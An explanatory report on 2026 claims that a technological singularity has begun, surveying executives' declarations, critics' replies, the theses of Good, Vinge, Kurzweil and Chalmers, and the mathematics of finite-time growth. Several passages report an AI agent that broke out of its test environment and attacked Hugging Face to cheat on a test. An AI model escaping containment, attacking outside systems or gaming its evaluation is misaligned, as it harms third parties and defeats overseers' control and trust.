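# Recognising a technological singularity: criteria, milestones and social acceptance

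## Who says the singularity has begun, and what the words mean

A technological singularity is a supposed turning point after which humans can no longer predict or control technological change. The idea goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined machines that design better machines, and Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil later popularised it under its present name. For decades, people argued about when it might come. In 2026, several leaders of companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) said it had already begun, and a number of researchers replied that it had not.

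Both camps use a few key terms loosely. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on which tasks count, how well the AI must do them, and how to test it. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field. Both terms describe a system's capability, whereas recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems, which are then better at developing the next ones. Shivam explains in *AI singularity explained* that writers usually treat AGI as a milestone that could come before a singularity. Announcing AGI is therefore different from announcing a singularity, yet one of the four singularity declarations Shivam lists was about AGI.

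### The declarations

The current series of claims that the singularity has begun starts with Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In June 2025 he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his blog, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, from which nothing can return, and "takeoff" is the field's term for a steep rise in what AI can do. The rest of the essay is more guarded. Altman argues mainly that existing AI tools help researchers build better AI, and he mentions scientists who say they have become two or three times as productive. He calls this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and concedes that it differs from an AI system updating its own code without people. He expects the singularity to happen "bit by bit", with each wonder becoming routine. He doesn't say what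 would prove him wrong, and such a test would be hard to state because his gradual account fits a year of normal daily life as well as a year of upheaval.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and has his own AI business, said in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity". *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the remark with no accompanying criterion.

On 23 March Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, made a claim about AGI that did come with a criterion. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* records the exchange. Fridman proposed what he called a "ridiculous definition": an AI that could essentially do Huang's job, meaning that it could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. He asked whether that was five, ten, 15 or 20 years away. "I think it's now," Huang answered. "I think we've achieved AGI." He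 then narrowed the claim considerably. Fridman had not required the company to last, so a simple app that a few billion people used for 50 cents would qualify, even if it went out of business soon after. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent", so his answer to the first half of Fridman's definition, whether an AI could do his job, was no.

Demis Hassabis, then head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, was more careful in May, saying that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam dates the remark to 20 May, after Google's developer conference, while Kahn says it was made on a Stanford University podcast. Hassabis also described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal, which implies that the singularity is still to come. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also wrote about the future that month, saying in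 issue 458 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2026), that people "might soon" be able to build an AI system smart enough to develop its own successor.

The July declarations followed an internal security test in which an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test. On 22 July Musk answered a post about this and other recent advances with "We are in the Singularity." Three days later the *Relentless* podcast published an interview in which Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity. This is the moment." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) mentions the Hugging Face breach alongside this remark, but in the passages it quotes, Altman doesn't cite the breach or anything else as proof. He talked about how he felt, saying that for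 the first time in more than a decade he was thinking about what comes after superintelligence. Musk came closer to giving a reason about a week later, when he said that AI was "already superhuman at many things", as quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

Huang turned to AGI again on Sunday 6 September, three days after OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra. He wrote on X that Astra, trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, had achieved AGI. As Roytburg (2026) notes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, his claim no longer included the billion-dollar company. Unlike the others, Huang has dismissed talk of the singularity as speculative and "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*

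Clark made the most formal declaration in October, in the Per Jacobsson Foundation Lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank in Bangkok. Asianet Newsable (2026) quotes him as saying that this year had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun" and that "The singularity is here." His criterion, taken from Vinge, was a moment when AI speeds up science to a pace that people struggle to keep up with. As evidence, he pointed to how quickly AI had improved at hard problems in mathematics, physics and biology. This criterion differs from the one he had been waiting for in May, so he could declare the singularity without claiming that any AI had built its successor. He still put part of it in the future, since he expected the pace of science as a whole to rise "in the coming years".

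On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that he had worked out with the company's model Claude. Two days later Elon Musk replied to a post about it: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (Mint, *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'*). El Cronista (2026) points out that he did not identify the model or present specific evidence. The same day, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded to the announcement by writing that superintelligence was arriving soon. Giella (2026) adds in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that nobody had yet checked the proof.

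Journalists and commentators then began making their own declarations. On 27 November, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) denied that a "post-human Singularity" had come, because human researchers still set the agenda, but said in the same sentence that "the threshold has clearly been crossed". It is unclear which threshold this means. A day later, Bauschard's *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026) made a similar case from a single week of claimed results, including the Riemann proof and a proposal about quantum gravity.

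### The replies

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, answered "No, and nor does Altman" when a journalist asked whether the singularity had arrived (TechCentral, 2026). Shivam supports this answer by pointing out that Altman had said only a month earlier that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Russell's answer holds if the singularity means AI that carries out AI research by itself. It is a weaker objection to the gradual singularity in Altman's 2025 essay, because Altman conceded there that no such AI existed.

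Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville told Popular Science that in a singularity, machines take over the process of doing science and engineering, and progress then becomes too quick for people to follow. "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity," he said. Clark took almost exactly the same idea of progress too quick to follow from Vinge. But he told the IMF audience that human scientists would gain power by supervising hundreds or thousands of AI experts, which means they would not have been replaced, as Yampolskiy's criterion requires.

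The most thorough reply came from Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of AI companies. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he complains that none of the executives has defined the word, and he tests several definitions himself. If it means technology beyond human control, he argues that we haven't reached it, because people can still switch the systems off, and the agent that attacked Hugging Face ran because someone at OpenAI had launched it without the usual safeguards. If it means humans merging with computers, as Kurzweil defines it, that plainly hasn't happened. For Good's definition, a machine that surpasses every human intellect, Marcus uses ten tasks from his bet with the AI researcher Miles Brundage, which include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. He judged that current AI could do two at most, though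 that was in the summer of 2026, before Astra and the autumn's mathematics, and he did the scoring himself. His argument is harder to rebut than Russell's because it doesn't depend on any one definition. He does concede that Hassabis's "foothills" is "safer".

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied sarcastically to Musk's November post. If superintelligence had arrived, he asked in effect, where was the car that could drive itself anywhere without human help, as most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours? He added that robots could not come close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. Readers objected that driverless cars already carry paying passengers, and that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. A larger problem is that LeCun counts physical skill as part of intelligence, while a claim about "nearly every intellectual field" could leave driving out.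 NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) notes that researchers share no threshold for AGI or superintelligence, so Musk and LeCun could each be right by his own threshold.

James Barrat, an author who has long warned about advanced AI, agreed with Altman, citing the Hugging Face breach as evidence that AI had "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group disagreed. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escape from human control would be one part of a singularity, but that the AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, and that the agent in the breach was pursuing a task people had given it. The two men disagree mainly about what counts as a singularity, rather than about what happened at Hugging Face.

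TechCentral questioned two South African experts, Steven Boykey Sidley and Benjamin Rosman, who both take recursive self-improvement as the test but disagree on whether it has started. Sidley says it has, because Claude will design and write the next version of Claude. Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, would not confidently say so, and TechCentral notes that Sidley's central claim is a forecast. The best evidence for Sidley's view is Anthropic's disclosure that, as of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. Whether that counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. The programmer Willison (2026) defines it as AI systems helping to train their successors, which already happens. Axios says the full version requires AI to do this repeatedly and with minimal human guidance. In August it reported that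 the industry had not reached that point, because people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

A commentary from the University of Sydney argues that today's systems cannot improve themselves, because a language model's network stops changing once its training ends. This is true of an individual model, but it doesn't refute Sidley's argument, because the model can still write code for the next one.

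### Three questions in one dispute

Barrat and Jackson disagree about the criterion for the claim that the singularity has begun, meaning the condition that would make the claim true. Sidley and Rosman agree on the criterion but disagree about whether the evidence shows that it has been met. People arguing about the singularity keep confusing these two questions. Evidence is anything that gives reason to think the criterion is met.

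Much of the evidence in this field comes from two kinds of measurement, benchmarks and time horizons. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, the best scores rose from about 60% to nearly 100% in a year, according to Stanford figures cited by TechCentral. By then OpenAI had stopped using it because its problems come from public code that is also used to train models, and a model may score well on problems it has already seen. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, found a rise from about four minutes for a Claude model of March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026, as Shivam reports. These figures can show that AI is improving fast, but they can't show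 that a singularity has begun until someone says what score or horizon would amount to one, which none of the executives has done.

The third question is what makes people accept the claim. Acceptance means that the relevant groups treat a claim as settled and act on it, whether or not it is true. For example, the founders of the payments company Stripe told investors in August that they had been running the firm since January on the basis that the singularity had come.

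Huang's claim about AGI shows that a clear criterion, evidence that it has been met, and acceptance of the claim don't always go together. In March the criterion was clear because Fridman had supplied it, but the evidence was missing. Gil Luria, an analyst at the financial firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that until someone sees a billion-dollar business built by one person with a model, or by an agent alone, "it's a hypothetical". If an agent did build one, it would meet Fridman's criterion, but anyone who wants AGI to have the versatility of a well-educated adult, as a widely cited definition does, could still object that a short-lived app doesn't prove such versatility. When Huang repeated the claim in September without the criterion, people argued about Huang himself. The head of a cryptocurrency company called him the "most credible referee", while Marcus asked whether Huang, who sells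 the chips, had a financial incentive to declare AGI.

Investors also reacted, though it is unclear to what. On the first trading day after the post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, which depends heavily on OpenAI's success, rose 15%. Luria attributed this to Astra putting OpenAI back in the lead among AI developers, which investors could believe without believing in AGI.

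## What the main singularity theses assert

Clark took his criterion from Vinge, and Marcus tested the executives' claims against Good and Kurzweil. These older writers, and John von Neumann before them, disagree about what a singularity is. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technology in mind, while Good wrote about machines that design machines and made his whole argument without using the word "singularity".

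### The original claims

The record of von Neumann's view is one sentence in a 1958 memorial tribute, in which his friend Stanislaw Ulam paraphrased a conversation between them. Vinge (1993) quotes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The two mathematicians had talked about how technology and "the mode of human life" kept changing faster, which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The only mechanism Ulam mentions is acceleration. It is hard to say what would confirm the idea, because he gives no date or rate and doesn't say which human affairs would have to stop. A long slowdown in technology would count against it.

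The version from the statistician Good (1966) is much easier to test. His essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, usually dated to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. If somebody built a machine that met the definition and its designs were no better than ours, Good would be wrong about the mechanism. He also thought the machine would probably exist before 2000. That forecast was wrong, but it doesn't refute his claim about what would happen if such a machine were built.

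Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often drop this proviso. Good evidently thought an intelligence explosion was compatible with human control.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the word "singularity" on a panel at an AI conference in 1982, as he recalled in an interview published by Orban (2024) in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as his first in print on the subject. In that piece he compared the singularity to the centre of a black hole, which no one can see into. In his fuller 1993 essay, he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the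 human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four possible routes: AI, large computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge bases his mechanism on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows. People can try out possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster, and a superhuman mind would run such simulations faster still. Vinge thought such a mind would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

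Vinge was unusual in also listing signs to watch for. Machines would take over increasingly high-level work until they caused lasting unemployment, and radical ideas would become commonplace sooner. In 1998 he added that if developers of very large systems turned from deterministic software to methods more like biology, the singularity was probably on its way. Developers have largely made this change, since they now train their most capable AI systems on data and can't fully predict how those systems will behave. But the change is weaker evidence than it looks, because training methods could spread without ever producing a superhuman mind.

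Vinge also took seriously the possibility that the singularity would not happen. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which big software projects collapse, demand for faster hardware falls and progress in chips stalls. He explained this with a half-joking rule, Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, which holds that the best achievable effectiveness of software, E, grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, H, so that E = k log H for some constant k. Each thousandfold increase in hardware power would then add the same amount to E. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, and he never said how to measure E.

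In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil described the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He based this on a "law of accelerating returns", under which each generation of technology supplies the tools for the next, so progress is exponential, and when one technology reaches its limits another takes over. He expected human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. The sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps both dates and predicts that people will connect their brains to computers in the cloud, multiplying their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. Much of this can be checked. A lasting break in the growth of computing power per dollar would weaken the case for the mechanism, and the forecast would be wrong if people had not merged with computers by 2045.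 Human-level AI in 2029 would confirm the first date but wouldn't show that this merger was going to happen.

### Sorting the theses

In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, divided these ideas into accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good). He argued that modest versions of the three are compatible, since technology may speed up, produce smarter minds and let those minds improve themselves. The bold versions conflict. Someone who extends today's curves to predict the year 2099 assumes that the curves will still hold after superhuman minds arrive. The event horizon school denies that anyone can make such predictions, and the intelligence explosion school expects growth to exceed what those curves predict.

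Anders Sandberg, who models future technologies, drew finer distinctions in his 2010 overview of singularity models, which lists nine meanings of the term. They include infinite progress and an inflexion point, where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. An inflexion point is almost the reverse of what Good described, although both would involve a period of very rapid change. In 2016 the computer scientist Amnon Eden emphasised a discontinuity in human history and the superintelligence that brings it about. This pair of ideas is useful because it excludes progress that is merely rapid, and it also excludes von Neumann's idea, if Vinge read him correctly.

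### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers gave Good's idea its most careful form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system of at least human-level intelligence and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI, before long.
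2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

"Before long" allows centuries and "soon after" allows decades, so Chalmers commits himself to far less speed than Vinge does. Each line also holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, ban or lack of interest stops the work. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk, complained on the site of the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The comparison with the mouse ranks the three but doesn't supply a scale, and that lack matters for the third premise.

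Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, and if evolution could produce intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to as well. The best-known objectors are John Searle, who held that a program doesn't understand anything merely by manipulating symbols, and Roger Penrose, who held that human thought involves something no computer can calculate. Chalmers replies that his argument concerns what systems can do, so a machine that behaved intelligently without understanding or consciousness would still count. This answers Searle but doesn't fully answer Penrose, who thinks no computer could produce the behaviour itself. Against Penrose, Chalmers has to rely on the evidence that the brain works by ordinary, computable processes.

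Chalmers bases the second premise on what he calls extendible methods, ways of building a system that people can improve to get a more intelligent one. Programming and machine learning look extendible, but he observes that having children does not, because it reliably produces human-level intelligence and nobody knows how to make it produce much more. The main objection is that the first AI might come from a method that isn't extendible. For instance, researchers might build a working exact copy of a brain without learning how to build a better one. Chalmers accepts that emulation alone may not be extendible, but expects that people who could run a brain on a computer could also speed it up, experiment on it and in time find other methods.

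The third premise carries most of the weight. Prinz (2012), a philosopher who commented on the paper, describes its support as a simple induction, in which each level of intelligence leads to the next. The induction depends on Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", according to which an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that each generation is better than the one before by a constant factor δ. After n generations,

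Iₙ = I₀ × δⁿ,

where I₀ is the starting level. If δ is 1.1, a gain of 10% each time, intelligence passes ten times its starting level after 25 generations and goes on rising.

Now suppose that the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before. Each machine still designs a better one, but however long this continues, the total never rises more than about 21% above the start. Good's observation that smarter machines can design still smarter ones therefore does not establish an explosion, which also depends on the size of the later gains. Chalmers answers that small differences in ability often have large results. Alan Turing's brain was not so different from an average person's, yet Turing helped to invent the computer. This is a fair point about one step, but it gives little reason to expect large results from the fiftieth, when the easier discoveries may already have been made.

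Another objection is that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so multiplying it by 1.1 makes no sense. Chalmers replies that his argument doesn't need general intelligence, only some capacity that helps a system build others with more of that same capacity and that tends to bring other important abilities with it. This preserves the form of the argument, but somebody still has to identify the capacity and show that it behaves this way. Measurements of how much AI contributes to AI research are relevant to that task.

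### Walsh's objections

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, raised six objections to the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence. He did not deny that machines might surpass people.

Two of Walsh's six objections concern what intelligence is. Walsh argued that a dog that thought much faster still would not learn chess. Vinge had used the same example in 1993 to separate "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running at high speed, from "strong superhumanity", which differs in kind. The objection therefore applies to anyone who infers superintelligence from faster chips, but not to Vinge. It is also less reassuring when the faster mind is human, because a good scientist who could do a thousand years of thinking in a week would be useful, at least until they had to wait for an experiment. Walsh also objects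 that singularity theorists treat human intelligence as a special point on the scale. Chalmers answers that people are the designers of AI. A machine that passes the human level is the first one able to design AI better than its makers can, which makes that level important for this purpose even if it is not special in nature.

Walsh's next two arguments are more damaging. He distinguishes being good at a task from being good at improving one's ability at the task. A program can learn to play Go better than any person without getting better at designing learning programs. He adds that returns may diminish, as in the shrinking series above. The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar point in a mailing-list debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), noting that computers had sped up enormously over the century without much increase in the rate of progress. Hal Finney, a programmer, answered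 that computers might still have been too weak to make much difference and that there could be a threshold, but neither man had the data to settle the question.

Walsh's remaining objections are that physics limits what any machine can do, and that some problems are so hard that exponentially growing computing power barely helps, while others have no algorithm at all. These limits rule out unlimited intelligence, but Chalmers's conclusion concerns only a system far more intelligent than humans, and nobody has given a good reason to think that the limits lie just above human intelligence. A machine can also be extremely useful if it gives approximate answers to problems that it can't solve exactly. Roman Yampolskiy, who later denied that the singularity had begun in 2026, replied to all six objections and reached conclusions close to Walsh's, though he thought a singularity more likely. The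 six objections don't rule out superintelligence, but they make the intelligence explosion depend on a fact about returns that Good and Chalmers largely assumed.

### The prediction horizon

Kurzweil makes forecasts about his singularity, but Vinge at times defined his as the point beyond which forecasting fails. In a 1990s interview, reposted as Wired's *Singular Visionary* (2010), he said that things are "completely unknowable" beyond it. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), Hanson invited 34 people to examine the idea. Thirteen sent comments, Vinge replied, and a two-week discussion followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology.

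The claim of unknowability drew the most criticism. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that Vinge had joined three claims: that progress would become nearly vertical, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what came next. The first two could be true even if the third was false. Bostrom thought one could predict, for instance, that a superintelligence would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that competing agents would follow economic incentives. Knowing the values of the people who built the first superintelligence would also help with prediction, if they succeeded in passing those values on to it. His most telling objection was that if nothing about the world after the singularity can be known, no one has any reason to try to make it go well.

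The physicist Michael Nielsen asked what "unpredictable" meant. Predicting an event means giving some outcomes a higher probability than others, which doesn't require certainty. By that definition, even a superintelligence is partly predictable, because it can't send signals faster than light or solve problems that mathematicians have proved intractable. How far ahead people can predict depends on what they are predicting. The laws of physics may hold for ever, while a guess about wages or governments could be useless within a decade.

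Hanson objected that goldfish can't understand people because they have no abstract thought at all, whereas humans can reason about minds in general, and groups of humans can manage things too complex for any one member. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this and fell back on the weaker claim that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found little to object to in that version. But Vinge never quite gave up the stronger one. In 2005 he spoke of a world "less knowable/predictable than before", but in 2007 he wrote that the events would be as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm.

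Finney also used the animal comparison, but to suggest that people might predict the few things about superhuman minds that matter most to them without understanding the minds themselves. Butterflies don't understand people, but they fly away from large animals, and that simple rule works on humans too. Ants, fleas and cockroaches do well in our houses.

Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, thought the horizon would move. As people approached the singularity, their own intelligence would grow and they would see further, so the singularity would always be in the future. A contributor writing as den Otter objected, in an exchange preserved by Legg (1998), that the emergence of superintelligence would be a real event at a fixed date. They were talking about different things. If people can usefully forecast h years ahead, their horizon in year t lies at t + h. If h stays at twenty years,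 the horizon recedes by a year every year and nobody reaches it. For the horizon to stay at a fixed date, h has to shrink by exactly one year per year. People would then see forecasts fail in sequence, with ten-year forecasts starting to fail ten years before the date and five-year forecasts five years before it. Den Otter's event doesn't require this pattern, because he defined it by what machines can do and left prediction out of the definition.

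Vinge partly accepted Lorrey's position. He told Orban in the interview that the roboticist Hans Moravec had agreed with everything Vinge said in 1982 except the name. Moravec intended to "ride that curve" and expected the change to look smooth to anyone taking part. Vinge allowed that the horizon might be "a moot point" if people became smarter on the way. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, later examined the contrast between insiders and outsiders in more detail.

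Poor foresight alone can't distinguish a singularity from earlier changes, since nobody in 1798 could have predicted the world of 1898. Vinge explained a better test in a 1997 interview, which More quotes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. If Mark Twain were brought forward to the present, someone could explain to him how everything works in a day or two, but a goldfish would never understand. Twain hadn't foreseen 1997, so the test concerns understanding after the fact. By that standard, the printing press and the computer were not singularities. A discovery would qualify only if humans could not understand it even after a patient explanation.

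In the list debate, Damien Sullivan argued that the singularity had in a sense already happened, because companies routinely make things, such as the Boeing 747, that no single person fully understands. Modern industry passed the limits of individual understanding long ago, so the goldfish test picks out something new only if the standard is what a whole team of specialists could understand, given time and good explanations.

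### One world, different verdicts

In a hypothetical scenario, here called managed science, AI systems do as much science in five years as people would otherwise have done in a century. People choose the goals, specialists can follow every result once it is explained, and anyone in charge can switch the systems off. No system is better than the best human researchers at designing AI, so people still design each new generation, and the speed comes from running millions of copies.

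Changing one feature of this scenario gives a case this report calls "docile explosion". The systems surpass people in every intellectual field and design successors far more capable than themselves, but they remain obedient and release nothing without human approval.

| Thesis | Managed science | Docile explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as Ulam reported him | True if human affairs change enough | True if human affairs change enough |
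| Good's intelligence explosion | False: no ultraintelligent machine | True, and his proviso about docility is met |
| Chalmers's conclusion | Not met: AI+ has not arrived | True once the systems reach AI++ |
| Vinge's superhuman intelligence | False | True, though he was wrong about control |
| Vinge's horizon, by the goldfish test | False: explanation works | Open: depends on whether explanation still works |
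| Kurzweil | Rapid change, but no merger | Rapid change, but no merger |

Some define a singularity as technology escaping human prediction or control. By that definition, an intelligence explosion would not be a singularity if the machines stayed under human control and specialists could still follow what they did. Bostrom raised nearly this case in 1998, when he asked whether superintelligence and vertical progress without unpredictability would amount to a singularity. He regarded the question as purely verbal.

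Managed science is close to the singularity that Clark described to the IMF. Clark was using Vinge's criterion, but Vinge called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" in his 1993 essay and wrote that without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

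## Tests from growth: population, output and the mathematics of infinity

Most of these theses depend on intelligence, which has no agreed scale. Population and economic output are easier to measure. In mathematics, a singularity can be a point where a quantity becomes infinite, so one possible test is whether some growth curve is heading for such a point.

### Why exponential growth has no singular point

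A quantity A grows exponentially when its rate of increase is proportional to its size, dA/dt = cA. At 5% a year, it doubles about every 14 years. Its graph appears to bend upwards at some point, but changing the scale of the axes moves the bend. No date on an exponential curve is mathematically special, so nobody can locate a singularity from the curve's steep part.

Now suppose that the percentage growth rate itself rises as A rises:

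dA/dt = c·A^(1+e), with e above 0.

The growth rate is now c·A^e. Integrating from a starting value A0 gives A^(−e) = A0^(−e) − c·e·t. The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(c·e·A0^e), when A becomes infinite in a finite-time singularity. With c = 0.05, e = 0.5 and A0 = 1, this happens after 40 years.

| Year | A, if growth accelerates | Its growth rate per year | A, at a steady 5% |
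|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | 10% | 2.7 |
| 30 | 16 | 20% | 4.5 |
| 35 | 64 | 40% | 5.8 |
| 39 | 1,600 | 200% | 7.0 |

The first doubling takes 11.7 years and each later one takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years.

Growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example dA/dt = A·log(A). Each doubling of A takes less time than the last, but the times shrink only in roughly the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of those fractions grows without limit, so A has a finite value on every date. Economists usually model growth with powers of A, and in any such model, faster-than-exponential growth becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord argues that this follows from the choice of equation and may not be true of the world.

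He adds the physical condition that growth can't become infinite by a finite date unless the generation time, which is how long each round of improvement takes, shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every round takes at least a month, at most twelve rounds fit into a year, however large each improvement is. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove that any fixed delay before an improvement comes into use also prevents the explosion in their model.

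The equation above suggests a test, which is to plot the speed of improvement against the level reached, both on logarithmic scales, and measure the slope. In the equation, this slope is 1 + e. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes estimating the slope over a moving window and accepting a claim of singularity only if the slope exceeds 1 while physical limits such as memory and power are not yet holding growth back. The slope has to stay above 1 by some margin, because in Ord's example it is always above 1 but falls towards 1.

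Past data may not help much in telling whether a singularity is coming. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, assumes exponential progress while people design AI, and a finite-time singularity once AI reaches human level and takes over the design work. In his illustration, machines start at a hundredth of human ability and double every 18 months. They reach human level after ten years, and A becomes infinite about two years later. For the first ten years the data would look the same whether or not a singularity followed. Kendiukhov accepts that the current trend alone can't show whether one will, though he thinks the acceleration might begin before machines reach human level and so give some warning.

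Li and colleagues worked out how much warning an ideal observer would get. In their model, improvements arrive at random moments, each multiplies capability by the same factor, and they come more often as capability rises. The observer sees every improvement and already knows the starting rate. With e at 0.39, a value they use only for illustration, and improvements of 10% each, their approximate formula implies that the observer needs about 29 improvements to tell acceleration from steady growth with a 5% error rate. By then capability has risen about fifteenfold, and on average two-thirds of the time to the explosion has passed. If the improvements are 1% each, the observer needs about 130 of them but can tell sooner, after roughly two-fifths of the time. Real observers, who see product releases and unchecked manuscripts, would presumably do worse.

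Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The date at which the equation reaches infinity is useful as an upper limit on how long the model can hold, because something the equation leaves out must change the growth before then. The most famous of these dates was in November 2026.

### Friday 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population down, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might be better at protecting its members and improving their lives. They let the growth rate rise with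 population and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. This is the equation from the previous section with e close to 1. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero at 2026.87, and 0.87 of the way through 2026 is 13 November, a Friday. Their margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was partly a joke. The fit itself was serious and rather good, with a typical deviation of about 7% over some hundred generations.

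The formula can be compared with United Nations estimates of what happened next, here in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The recorded population fell below the curve in the 1990s. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) dates the change to around 1993, but Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found it still above the curve in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday.

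But the mechanism had failed well before that. Kendiukhov puts the end of the hyperbolic trend at about 1970. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then declined, whereas under the formula it would have passed 2% in 1977 and reached 3% by 1994. The total stayed above the curve for so long because the population had earlier grown faster than the formula required. Anyone who checked only the totals would have thought the formula was accurate for about twenty years after it had stopped describing how people were reproducing.

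The cause was that people had fewer children. Canal 26, an Argentine news channel, lists lower fertility, the growth of cities and wider access to education as causes. Von Foerster and colleagues had already proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to keep the population constant, and calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was then, according to IBTimes UK, although no such worldwide mechanism exists. The population is still growing because people live longer and many of them are young.

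Even if birth rates had not fallen, the curve would have stopped because human reproduction has a generation time. In the formula, each doubling takes about half the time remaining before the predicted population becomes infinite. In late 2024, the population would therefore have had to double within a year, which would have required every woman and girl alive to give birth twice.

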